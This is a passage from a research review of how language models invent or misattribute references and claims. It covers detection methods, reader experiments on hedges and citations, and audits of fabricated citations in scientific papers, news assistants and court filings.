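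The researchers report that 1.7% of the final answers contained a genuine error, counting only claims that the checker still rejected at the end. To estimate how many errors the checker had missed, a doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts. The result implies that about 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%). For example, one answer gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute, where the guideline gives 170.

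Across all 14,274 accepted claims, that would be about 450 missed errors (plausible range 95 to 963), compared with the 284 the checker caught. The true share of answers with an error is therefore probably well above 1.7%.

Running the whole process three times caught 71–80% of the 59 errors, compared with 36–41% for a single run. A second checker could also direct human attention to the riskiest claims. Of the claims that the first checker accepted but GPT-5.4 disputed, 27% were wrong, compared with 2% of the others, although only 11 claims were disputed.

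### Flagging invented names during writing

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built a probe that estimates, as the model writes, how likely each token is to belong to an invented name, date or citation. To train it, they had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and label such details in thousands of long answers.

On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers vary in meaning. The probe caught about 72% of invented details at a threshold that also flagged 10% of genuine ones. In a draft with 100 names and dates, 10 of them invented, it would flag about 7 invented details and 9 genuine ones. An editor could usefully look up all 16, but deleting them automatically would remove more genuine details than invented ones.

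The researchers also had the detector stop a model and make it decline to answer as soon as a score became too high. Reducing errors meaningfully this way eliminated about half of the correct answers. The detector is also less suited to catching false statements about real things. If a draft credits a real scientist with someone else's discovery, both names are real, so there is no invented name to flag. The scores are approximate, because a person who checked 50 of Claude's labels agreed with only 84% of them.

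### Whether a reference exists

Checking whether a cited work exists is much easier than checking whether it supports the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents a short program that tries each web link. If the page is missing, the program looks for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web. An archived copy means the link was once real, and if there is none, the link was probably invented.

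Ten systems with web search or research tools probably invented between 3% and 13% of their links. The researchers then let three models use a link-checking program while answering questions. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, ran the check but kept proposing links that had already failed it.

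The models may also have cited less. GPT-5.1 averaged 46 links per question in the main test and 11 in the second test, when it had the program. The second test used only a fifth of the questions and a different set-up, so the program may not explain the whole drop.

Instructions about which references to include can lead models to invent more of them. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) asked four models without web access to write paragraphs with references on 144 questions. They compared a plain request with four others. One limited the references to certain years, one asked for a survey of the field, one told the model not to claim access to memorised training documents, and one combined all three. The table shows the percentage of the 17,443 references that their software could confirm as real.

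| Request | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o | Qwen 2.5-14B | LLaMA 3.1-8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain | 38.1 | 23.5 | 9.0 | 6.8 |
| Limited years | 11.9 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Survey of the field | 47.5 | 20.3 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| No claims about training documents | 34.9 | 17.5 | 7.8 | 4.5 |
| All three combined | 10.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Limiting the publication years reduced the share of real references more than any other single constraint. The models nearly always kept to the date range, but the references they gave usually couldn't be found. All the ranges ended in 2025, and models from before then were trained on few recent papers, so a range of older years might have a smaller effect. Asking for a survey, by contrast, raised Claude Sonnet's share of real references.

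The unconfirmed references were not all invented. The software searched two scholarly databases and gave each possible match a score from 0 to 1:

Score = 0.60 × title + 0.20 × authors + 0.15 × year + 0.05 × venue

The software classed a reference as real if it scored at least 0.85, fabricated if it scored below 0.60, and unresolved if it scored in between. A real paper cited with the right title and authors but the wrong year and journal would score about 0.80 and remain unresolved. An invented reference with a real paper's title, year and journal but entirely different authors would get the same score. When the researchers checked 35 unresolved references by hand, 16 were fabricated, 4 were real and 15 remained uncertain. The software was more reliable when it gave a definite verdict. Of the 32 references it classed as real, 31 existed.

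### Whether a reference supports the claim

As the HalluHard results showed, models that can search invent far fewer references, but many of the real ones still don't support the claim. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) gave three open models biomedical research questions and tools for searching the literature. Only 0.7% of the 4,863 references they produced were fabricated. A model judge compared the 4,649 confirmed references with the claims they accompanied and rated 37% as supporting the claim, 47% as supporting part of it and 16% as pointing to the wrong paper.

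In one answer, a model wrote that a vaccine remained about 91% effective against symptomatic COVID-19. The figure was roughly right and the model named the right trial, but the reference number belonged to a study of eye disease. Across the whole set, checking only whether each reference exists would catch about 35 fabricated references and miss about 740 that led to the wrong paper.

These shares depend on the judge. A second model put the wrong-paper rate at 10.6%, and a small check by non-experts also found fewer such errors. Both models were given only titles and abstracts, which can omit supporting details. But when a judge read the full text for a sample of 149 references, the rate was still 16%.

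Automatic checkers also make mistakes. *Is this Citation on Point?* altered real citations in court opinions and legal briefs, then gave models the passage and the cited text and asked whether the text supported the passage. When the altered citation led to an unrelated case, the models caught at least 93% of the errors. When it led to the wrong page of the right case, they caught only 52–83% in briefs and 37–61% in court opinions.

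In about two-thirds of the wrong-page errors that GPT-5 missed, it justified its verdict with words that were not on the page. A stricter prompt therefore required models to confirm that any quoted words appeared on the page, and to accept a citation only if that page supported the specific claim. In briefs, this raised GPT-4.1's detection of wrong pages from 51.5% to 87.0%, but also raised its false alarms on good citations from 16.1% to 30.8%.

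Suppose a brief has 100 citations, 5 of them bad, and the bad ones are as hard to detect as these wrong pages. The table shows the expected results, along with those for Claude Opus 4.6. That model caught 77.3% of wrong pages under the stricter prompt and wrongly flagged 7.1% of good citations.

| Checker | Bad citations caught, of 5 | Good citations flagged, of 95 | Share of flags that are correct |
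|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1, original prompt | 2.6 | 15.3 | 14% |
| GPT-4.1, stricter prompt | 4.4 | 29.3 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, stricter prompt | 3.9 | 6.7 | 36% |

With the stricter prompt, GPT-4.1 catches about two more bad citations but also flags 14 more good ones, and its flags are no more likely to be correct than before. Claude Opus 4.6 catches almost as many bad citations with less than a quarter of the false alarms, so the choice of model matters at least as much as the prompt. The false-alarm rates may be slightly too high, because legal analysts disagreed with 16% of the study's labels when they reviewed a small sample of the briefs' citations.

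If a lawyer reads every citation that GPT-4.1 flags, the stricter prompt means reviewing about 34 instead of 18. That is probably worthwhile in a court filing, where one bad citation can lead to sanctions, and still much less work than reviewing all 100. If software deletes the flagged citations, the brief loses 29 good ones to remove 4 bad ones.

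## Experiments on how readers respond to hedges, quotes and citations

A hedge or citation helps if it leads readers to accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Researchers can measure this by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers that readers accept from the percentage of right answers they accept. Suppose readers accept 80% of both, and a warning lowers this to 50% of both. The difference is zero before and after, so the warning has made readers more suspicious but no better at spotting errors. If 90 of every 100 answers are right, readers who see the warning accept 3 fewer wrong answers and 27 fewer right ones per 100.

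### Where the hedges fall

Much of the recent work follows a 2024 experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, which compared confident answers with ones containing phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". Later papers disagree about what it found. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reports that hedging made people accept fewer answers without improving their accuracy. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports that "I'm not sure, but" reduced reliance on wrong answers in particular, and that "there is an uncertainty, but" worked less well.

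Poelitz and colleagues tested whether the effect depends on which answers are hedged. They used recordings of a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI tries to pick it out from 24 pieces, many of them similar. The person sees the AI's message but not the piece it chose. They showed these exchanges to 210 people in five groups of 41 to 43, who decided whether to accept each move or step in, for instance by undoing it or asking the AI to explain. About 36% of the AI's moves were right.

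One group saw the AI's original messages, and a second saw the same messages with a precise description of the chosen piece. Two more groups saw the description and hedges. For one of them, the researchers, who knew the right answers, hedged about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. For the other, a hedge appeared wherever the AI's own uncertainty was high. The last group saw the original messages and the puzzle board.

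| What readers saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 |
| Message with description | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 |
| Description, hedges placed by researchers | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 |
| Description, hedges placed by the AI's uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 |
| Original message and the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 |

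With the original messages, readers could not tell right moves from wrong ones. The researchers' hedges reduced acceptance of the wrong moves that carried one from 59%, with the description alone, to 34%. Acceptance of right moves fell from 79% to 74%, which was not statistically significant. Readers who saw the hedges made about as good decisions as those who could see the board.

A working system can't identify which of its answers are wrong, so hedges based on the AI's uncertainty are the more realistic test. Of the 42 moves hedged this way, 29 (69%) were wrong. But about 64% of all the moves were wrong, so hedges placed at random would have done nearly as well. Readers accepted 41% of the hedged wrong moves, down from 57% with the description alone, and 49% of the hedged right moves, down from 87%. Overall, this group did not differ significantly from the group that saw only descriptions,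 although its acceptance of right moves was 18 points lower. With about 42 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

On these moves, the AI's uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. The signals for factual questions discussed earlier mostly scored between 0.70 and 0.85, so hedges based on them would probably help readers more. Most of those hedges could still fall on right answers. If 10 of 100 answers are wrong, and a signal marks 7 of those along with 30% of the right ones, 27 of its 34 hedges would be on right answers.

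### How people interpret hedges

Readers also have to understand roughly how much doubt a hedge expresses. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) raise the concern, citing a 2025 paper by Steyvers and colleagues, that people may overestimate a model's confidence even when it hedges. They asked ten native speakers of each of seven languages to read answers with different hedges and give the lowest and highest probability that the AI seemed to assign to each answer being right.

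English speakers gave an average range of 39% to 61%, and Hindi speakers 39% to 68%. A single reader took a typical English hedge to cover about 23 points, and some readers' ranges for the same phrase did not overlap. Readers may disagree more than these figures suggest, because the researchers excluded people who gave low values to strong phrases or high values to weak ones. This removed three of the ten Hindi speakers.

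Interpretations also varied by language. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the weakest phrases than most other groups did, and Japanese speakers read less confidence into the strongest ones. A model wrote the phrases in each language, so some of this variation may come from the phrases it chose. Still, a developer who has tested hedges on English speakers can't assume a translation will convey the same degree of doubt.

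Models add to the problem by choosing hedges that don't reliably match the probabilities. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested nine models, without human readers, on simulated forecasts of events such as floods and cancer. The models had to describe each probability with one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". They usually chose the same phrase when given the same forecast again, but stronger phrases did not reliably correspond to higher probabilities. They did worse when describing how certain the forecast itself was, and supplying the key figures directly did not solve the problem. The score also penalized models for leaving phrases unused, so a poor result may partly reflect a narrow vocabulary.

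Numbers and highlighting avoid the ambiguity of words, but they didn't improve readers' decisions in an experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues. The researchers gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, and half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no sign of uncertainty. Each of the other three saw a different one: a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or shading on the most uncertain words. All four groups got between 62% and 66% of the questions right, with no significant difference.

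The displays did change how people behaved. Shading raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, and agreement rose on wrong answers as well as right ones. Scores for each step made people less likely to open the links provided, and web searches fell from 34% to 25% of questions. Readers may have relied on the scores instead of checking, which would be risky with a model that is often overconfident. The researchers suggest that the model's overconfidence is one reason accuracy did not improve.

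### Whether readers open the sources

Citations can make an answer seem more trustworthy even when they have nothing to do with it. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in its answers. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations to relevant web pages, and others saw citations to pages chosen at random from earlier participants' questions. Relevant citations raised trust most, but random ones also raised it compared with no citations. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

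Participants hovered over a citation, which displayed its web address, in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one (9.8%). They rated those answers as less trustworthy, but checking may not be the reason, because people may check answers they already doubt. The researchers did not measure whether participants caught errors.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people an AI's answers to difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to real and relevant web pages, and some with both.

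| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 |

When answers had no explanation or links, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong. Adding links to these answers led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, improving the difference between the two acceptance rates by 16 points. Chatbots usually explain their answers, however, so comparing explanations with and without links is more realistic. Adding links to an explanation reduced acceptance of wrong answers by only about 6 points, and people still accepted more than three-quarters of them.

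Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When people opened one, they spent 2.1 minutes on the question, compared with 1.1 minutes when they didn't, and rejected 37% of wrong answers rather than 24%. Participants chose whether to click, so some of this gain may be because those who clicked were more careful in general.

People were better at noticing when an explanation contradicted itself. For example, the AI's explanation for its wrong answer about Brazil put the country's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. Those figures make Brazil's share roughly half, which contradicts the answer. Participants accepted 70% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. This comparison rests on only three contradictory explanations, but it suggests that removing specific figures from a draft can make errors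 harder for readers to notice.

Specialists may value sources more than the general public does. In a randomized study by Carl, Wies and colleagues (2026), *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution*, 30 urologists compared ChatGPT with UroBot, a chatbot that answers from retrieved documents and shows a preview of the source text. Across ten cancer cases, the doctors rated 84% of UroBot's sources as verifiable, compared with 35% of ChatGPT's, and they preferred UroBot for trust. But UroBot's recommendations were more often correct (73% compared with 50%). The doctors may have trusted it more because it gave better advice, so the study can't isolate the effect of showing sources. Its main results are also ratings and preferences, which don't measure how many errors doctors would catch by reading the sources.

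Lack of time is a likely reason that readers don't check citations. In a survey reported in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026), 178 of 203 peer reviewers named it as an obstacle to verifying citations, even though checking a paper's evidence is part of their job.

### Showing the evidence beside the claim

A quotation saves the reader from opening a link and searching the page. In Worledge and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, raters checked quoted sentences faster than paraphrased ones. When GPT-4 wrote an answer from memory and software found citations for it afterwards, each sentence took about three times as long to check as a quoted one. Those sentences also had more citations to read, about three each versus 1.2 for quoted sentences. The experiment measured how quickly people checked the citations, but not whether quotations helped them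 catch more false claims.

In an older experiment, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true using ChatGPT's explanation, passages retrieved by a search, or no help. When the explanation was correct, people who read it were right 87% of the time, compared with 79% for those who read the passages and 61% for those with no help. When the explanation was wrong, the figures were 35%, 54% and 49%. The passages were therefore slightly less helpful than a correct explanation, but people who read them did much better than those who read a wrong one. The passages were not quotations inside an AI's answer, so the results may not fully apply to such quotations.

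Making an answer faster to check can also make people less careful. *HoT* (2025) presents a method in which a model highlights the facts from a question that it uses in its answer. In a test with 63 students, those who saw the highlights judged an answer in 47 seconds, against 62 for the others. They recognised more of the right answers (84% against 79%) but fewer of the wrong ones (55% against 72%).

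Whether that is an improvement depends on how often the model is wrong. If 90 of 100 answers are right, students with highlights would judge about 82 correctly, compared with 78 without. But they would catch only 5 or 6 of the 10 errors, instead of about 7. Overall accuracy would therefore rise even though more errors got through. The students' results varied widely, so the exact figures are uncertain. Quotations might make readers more critical than the highlights did, because they bring in outside evidence instead of marking words in the question.

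Other designs show the reader how a claim was produced. Law, Li and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot for analysing website visits, described in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*. It might report that 31.3% of users abandon their purchase after adding an item to the cart. A reader who hovers over the figure sees that 67.3% of all South African mobile visitors added an item and 36% reached the checkout. The 31.3% is the difference between these, so it is a share of all those visitors, not only of those who added an item.

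In one experiment with 90 people, this display made correct claims seem more accurate than they did with no explanation. In a second experiment, also with 90 people, it made incorrect claims seem less accurate than when people saw computer code or nothing. A good citation should have both effects. However, the system in the second experiment acted as a fact-checker and had already tested the claims against the data, so readers did not have to find every error themselves.

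*Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) placed excerpts that support and contradict a claim next to the answer. In a lab study, readers took away more in-depth information from the sources than with standard citations. None of these experiments compared quotations with plain links on both checking time and errors caught. The evidence that quotations speed up checking is therefore stronger than the evidence that they make it more effective.

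### The preference for decisive answers

A common objection to hedging is that users prefer decisive answers. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) mentions this preference as one reason models sound so confident, since developers train them on people's ratings of their answers. The four readers described earlier also found the heavily qualified paragraphs harder to read.

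People's preferences are a poor guide to what helps them. In an experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, people rated from 1 to 7 how well the AI justified its answers. Answers with an explanation but no links averaged 5.5 whether they were right or wrong. Training a model to raise such ratings could make its errors more persuasive.

Yona and colleagues reply that a model can limit its hedges to the doubtful details. The puzzle experiment partly supports this, because readers still accepted most of the right moves when hedges appeared only on wrong ones. But the hedges made the AI seem less confident even on right moves without a hedge. Readers rated its apparent confidence on those moves at 78 out of 100, compared with 89 when it never hedged.

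The shading in the medical experiment came closer to marking a single detail, and it made people agree with the AI more. But a shaded word doesn't necessarily mark a doubtful claim, because a model can assign similar probabilities to two synonyms and a high probability to the fact they both express. A written hedge on a doubtful date might work better. None of these experiments had people choose between a decisive answer and the same answer with one hedged detail, so they can't show how much such a hedge would reduce the answer's appeal.

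A decisive answer can also help readers catch errors if it is specific enough to check. In the puzzle experiment, adding a precise description of the chosen piece reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points, yet readers thought the AI sounded as confident as before.

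## Audits of published text and deployed systems

Audits show how often unsupported claims reach readers, but auditors can rarely explain why that rate changes, because they seldom know which model a writer used, what the prompt asked for or how carefully the writer checked the output. If errors fall after a journal starts checking references, for example, the checks may be the cause, or its authors may have switched to better models in the same months.

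### Non-existent references in research papers

The largest audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers 111 million references in about 2.5 million papers. It includes preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN. It also includes a random 10% of recent papers from PubMed Central, which holds peer-reviewed journal articles.

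They looked for references whose titles belong to no known work, in three steps:

1. Software extracts each title and looks for a close match in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two databases of academic papers. It finds one for 95.1% of references.
2. A language model removes unmatched entries that are not academic references, and the software tries again with better-extracted titles. This leaves 1.54% unmatched.
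3. The software searches Google Scholar for the rest. It accepts a reference if it finds the work, or if several papers cite the same title.

The remaining references include real works that the databases lack and references whose formatting confuses the software, as well as inventions. The share of unmatched references was fairly stable until late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the researchers treat that level as ordinary error and count only the rise above it as invented. If 1.0% of references had no match before ChatGPT and 1.4% had none later, the estimate would be 0.4%. This method estimates the total but doesn't show whether any particular reference is invented.

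| Collection | References checked (millions) | Estimated non-existent share, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| arXiv | 44.1 | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 21.2 | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 26.8 | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 19.2 | 0.27% | 8,140 |

SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities, has by far the highest rate, at about one reference in 52. But nearly two-thirds of the monthly total comes from the peer-reviewed articles in PubMed Central, apparently because the researchers scaled up their 10% sample to the whole collection.

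The widely quoted estimate of 146,932 non-existent references in 2025 assumes that the trends up to August continued until December. The researchers consider it a lower bound, because they checked only titles and allowed for mistakes in spelling and formatting. The Google Scholar check may also miss some invented references. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025) discusses a non-existent paper with 43 citations on Google Scholar, which the audit's software would probably accept because so many papers cite it. Tay points out that such "ghost references" existed before language models did, which is another reason to subtract the earlier error rate.

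ArXiv subfields with more signs of AI-assisted writing had more non-existent references (a correlation of 0.44), and individual papers showed the same pattern. This suggests that AI contributed to the rise, though there could be other causes, such as more citations of obscure works. Rates of non-existent references were highest in the social sciences and computer science, and among single authors and small teams. Last-named authors on affected arXiv papers had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than those on comparable papers. Less experienced authors may use AI more, and are less likely to recognise a false title in their own field.

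Invented references can look convincing. When one named a real researcher, that person had on average 69% more publications than the researchers named in comparable genuine references. A reviewer who recognises a prominent name in the right field has little reason to look the paper up.

Zhao and colleagues argue that the problem is spread thinly across many papers rather than caused by a few careless authors. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 percentage points. If the papers in the second group have reference lists of average length, they account for at most about a quarter of arXiv's non-existent references.

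The argument is weaker for SSRN, where the share of papers with at least half of their references unmatched rose by 2.0 percentage points. Half of the references in 2% of papers is 1% of all references, and the total estimate for SSRN is 1.91%. A small group of such papers could therefore account for half of the problem or more. A simple check for papers with many unmatched references would find that group quickly, but it would do little about the occasional fake in an otherwise sound paper.

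### How many fakes moderators and journals catch

Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv moderators had rejected before posting and found that, by August 2025, about 2.2% of their references did not exist, several times the rate in accepted papers. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of non-existent references passed moderation. Moderators do not systematically check reference lists, so this does not show that such a check would fail. They probably rejected these manuscripts for other faults that tend to accompany invented references.

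Journals did not remove many non-existent references either. The researchers followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions in PubMed Central and found that 85.3% of the non-existent references were still present. This figure covers only accepted papers, so journals may stop more fakes by rejecting preprints. The top tenth of journals by scientific impact had markedly lower rates of non-existent references and the bottom tenth had markedly higher ones, but rates in between ranged from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear pattern.

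The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports a similar result from a second audit. Researchers at Columbia University and elsewhere found that the rate of fabricated references in biomedical papers had grown more than twelvefold since 2023. The PubMed Central figures suggest that the rate started very low and may still be low. However, the fabricated references often appeared in review articles, which doctors use when they write clinical guidelines.

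### Better models and more fake references

Tests of the newest models seem to contradict these audits. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models, using 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. One was Walters and Wilder's 2023 finding that 55% of the works ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews were fake. Given the same prompts, recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a reference, although some others still did. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a commentary on the study, describes the leading models' rate of invented references as at or approaching zero.

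Queen and Zou classify the 2023 finding as "expired", along with 21 others. They call a finding expired when the trend across models falls to a fifth of the original effect or less. A fifth of a 55% fabrication rate is 11%, so the problem may remain even after the finding has expired. They found that some related weaknesses have lasted longer, with models still inventing the names of software packages and hallucinating about specialised subjects, though less than before.

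The two results are compatible, partly because they describe different periods. The large audit ends in August 2025, more than a year before the newest models in the Stanford test came out. Journal articles also take months to reach print, so many of the audited papers must have been written well before then. This delay explains less about arXiv, where authors can post a paper soon after finishing it and where the rate was still rising when the data ended.

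Many authors may also use weaker models than the ones that did best in the test. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, a March 2026 audit of ten commercial models, examined 69,557 citations and describes the improvement as "provider-specific". None of the models gave a formal citation in 3,030 responses to prompts that did not ask for one, so all the fabricated citations followed a request to cite. Dropping that request would eliminate the fake references but leave the claims with no references at all.

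The same audit tested a filter that keeps a reference only if at least three models generate it. This raised accuracy from 16.5% to 95.6%. However, models are most likely to generate the same reference when the paper is famous, so a literature review built this way would probably omit recent and specialised work.

Wider use can also cancel out better models. The share of non-existent references in published papers depends on three things:

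Non-existent share = share of references supplied by models × share of those invented × share of inventions that authors leave in

The table uses made-up numbers to show the effect.

| Situation | Supplied by models | Invented | Left in by authors | Non-existent references in papers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Weak model, little use | 4% | 20% | 50% | 0.4% |
| Better model, wide use | 40% | 2% | 50% | 0.4% |
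| Better model, wide use, no checking | 40% | 2% | 100% | 0.8% |

In the second row, the model is ten times as reliable, but readers see just as many fake references. In the third, authors have stopped checking because the model is so rarely wrong, and the number of fakes readers see doubles. Models that search the web can also find ghost references that already have entries in Google Scholar, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these. A model that cites one would be repeating an earlier fabrication, and a quick search would seem to confirm it.

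Extending the audit to papers from late 2026 would show which explanation matters most. If old models are the main cause, the rate of fake references should fall as authors replace them, first in preprints and later in journals. If the rate keeps rising, researchers would need to know which model each author used, whether it could search, and how many of its references the author removed. A fall would also be hard to interpret, because The Decoder reports that platforms such as arXiv have begun to impose sanctions, which could reduce fake references even if models had not improved. A journal could isolate the effect of a reference check by applying it to a random half of its submissions and comparing the two halves.

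*When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models and found that in 2026 the models had a median age of 531 days when the results appeared online. A hallucination rate in a new journal article therefore typically describes a model about a year and a half old. Turner cites an article from April 2026 that drew conclusions about generative AI in general from GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

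### Products that search and cite

For products that retrieve documents, whether a source supports the answer matters more than whether it exists. SourceCheckup (Wu and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2025) tests this for medical answers by comparing each statement with the references a model gives for it. *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), an article from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), summarised the early result as showing that widely used models could not back up their claims. Those models are now obsolete, but the HalluHard results showed that much newer models with web search still have this weakness.

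Legal research companies sell tools that retrieve cases and statutes before answering. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that such tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. These rates may combine invented cases with misreadings of real ones, which take a lawyer much longer to find. The companies have had time to improve their tools since the test, so the range is a poor guide to current products.

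The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to organise a much broader test of news answers. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered current-affairs questions in 14 languages. The table gives the share of answers with each kind of fault, as reported in the Association for International Broadcasting's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*.

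| Fault | Share of answers |
|---|---:|
| At least one significant issue of any kind | 45% |
| Serious sourcing problem, such as a missing, misleading or incorrect attribution | 31% |
| Major accuracy problem, such as an invented detail or outdated information | 20% |

The 45% includes accurate answers that failed to name their source, so it is not an error rate, though it is sometimes quoted as one. The 20% is closer to a rate of false statements, but it also includes errors other than hallucination. For example, an answer that names a minister who left office last week may match its source and be wrong only because the article is old.

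Gemini also raised the average considerably, so a single figure for "AI assistants" doesn't describe any of the four well. According to the EBU's press release (2025), 76% of Gemini's answers had significant issues, mainly because of poor sourcing. That was more than double the share for any other assistant. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%.

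The BBC had run an earlier test by itself. EBU reports that the assistants had improved since then, but warns that the results from many publishers are not directly comparable with the BBC's first study. The comparison also cannot show why the assistants improved, because the companies could have changed the model, the search program, the instructions or their agreements with publishers.

*Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* reports a more favourable result. Mirac Suzgun and colleagues, at Stanford and the company Together AI, asked six models with web search about the daily news and found the answers generally accurate. The models did best when the question was in English and contained no false information. Their errors usually occurred because the search had returned unhelpful articles. In those cases, a stricter instruction to stay within the source could at best lead the model to decline to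 answer, because it would still have the wrong source.

The two tests used different questions and standards, so comparing their results doesn't show how much assistants improved. The EBU's journalists also penalised poor attribution, which matters to publishers and to readers who want to check a claim but doesn't make an answer wrong.

### Errors that pass professional review

Organisations with experienced reviewers also publish invented material. In June 2026, the technology site TechRadar reported that a study of AI published by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG contained many hallucinations (Hale, 2026). In the same article, GPTZero warned that citation hallucinations are rising, though the company sells tools for detecting AI-written text and so benefits from concern about the problem. Checking other organisations' figures is a large part of KPMG's business, so it is more likely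 that nobody compared each reference with its source than that the firm lacked reviewing skill.

Court filings provide a longer record, because judges describe the errors in public rulings. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two lawyers used ChatGPT to research a claim against an airline. Their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist and included invented quotations from them. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of such rulings, records that the lawyers at first stood by the cases. They submitted what they said were copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty, partly because the lawyers had persisted after the court questioned the citations.

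Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of court cases involving AI hallucinations. It includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, apart from a few decisions in which judges themselves may have used AI. The database listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it listed 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill AI, a software vendor that analysed the data. A separate list of British cases, which also includes suspected ones, reached 100 in late October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

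Charlotin's total grew by 729 in under five months, or about five cases a day. Some of that growth may come from older rulings he added later, and from judges and opposing lawyers looking harder for fakes. The count omits fakes that no one noticed, and it can't be turned into an error rate because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI.

Checking that each cited case exists would have exposed the *Mata* filing immediately, but it would miss other kinds of fabrication. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that ChatGPT made up police testimony in an appeal against a murder conviction. Testimony is part of the trial record, so searching a case-law database would not reveal that it was false.

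A filing can also misrepresent real cases. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa's commentary on AI failures, describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing did not appear in the decisions he had cited. He chaired his firm's subcommittee on AI, and the firm had an AI policy and more than 200 trained employees. His correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases, and the court ordered him to pay $2,500. Software that compares quotations with their sources would have flagged the original filing but passed the corrected one, which contained no invented quotations and was still wrong about the law.
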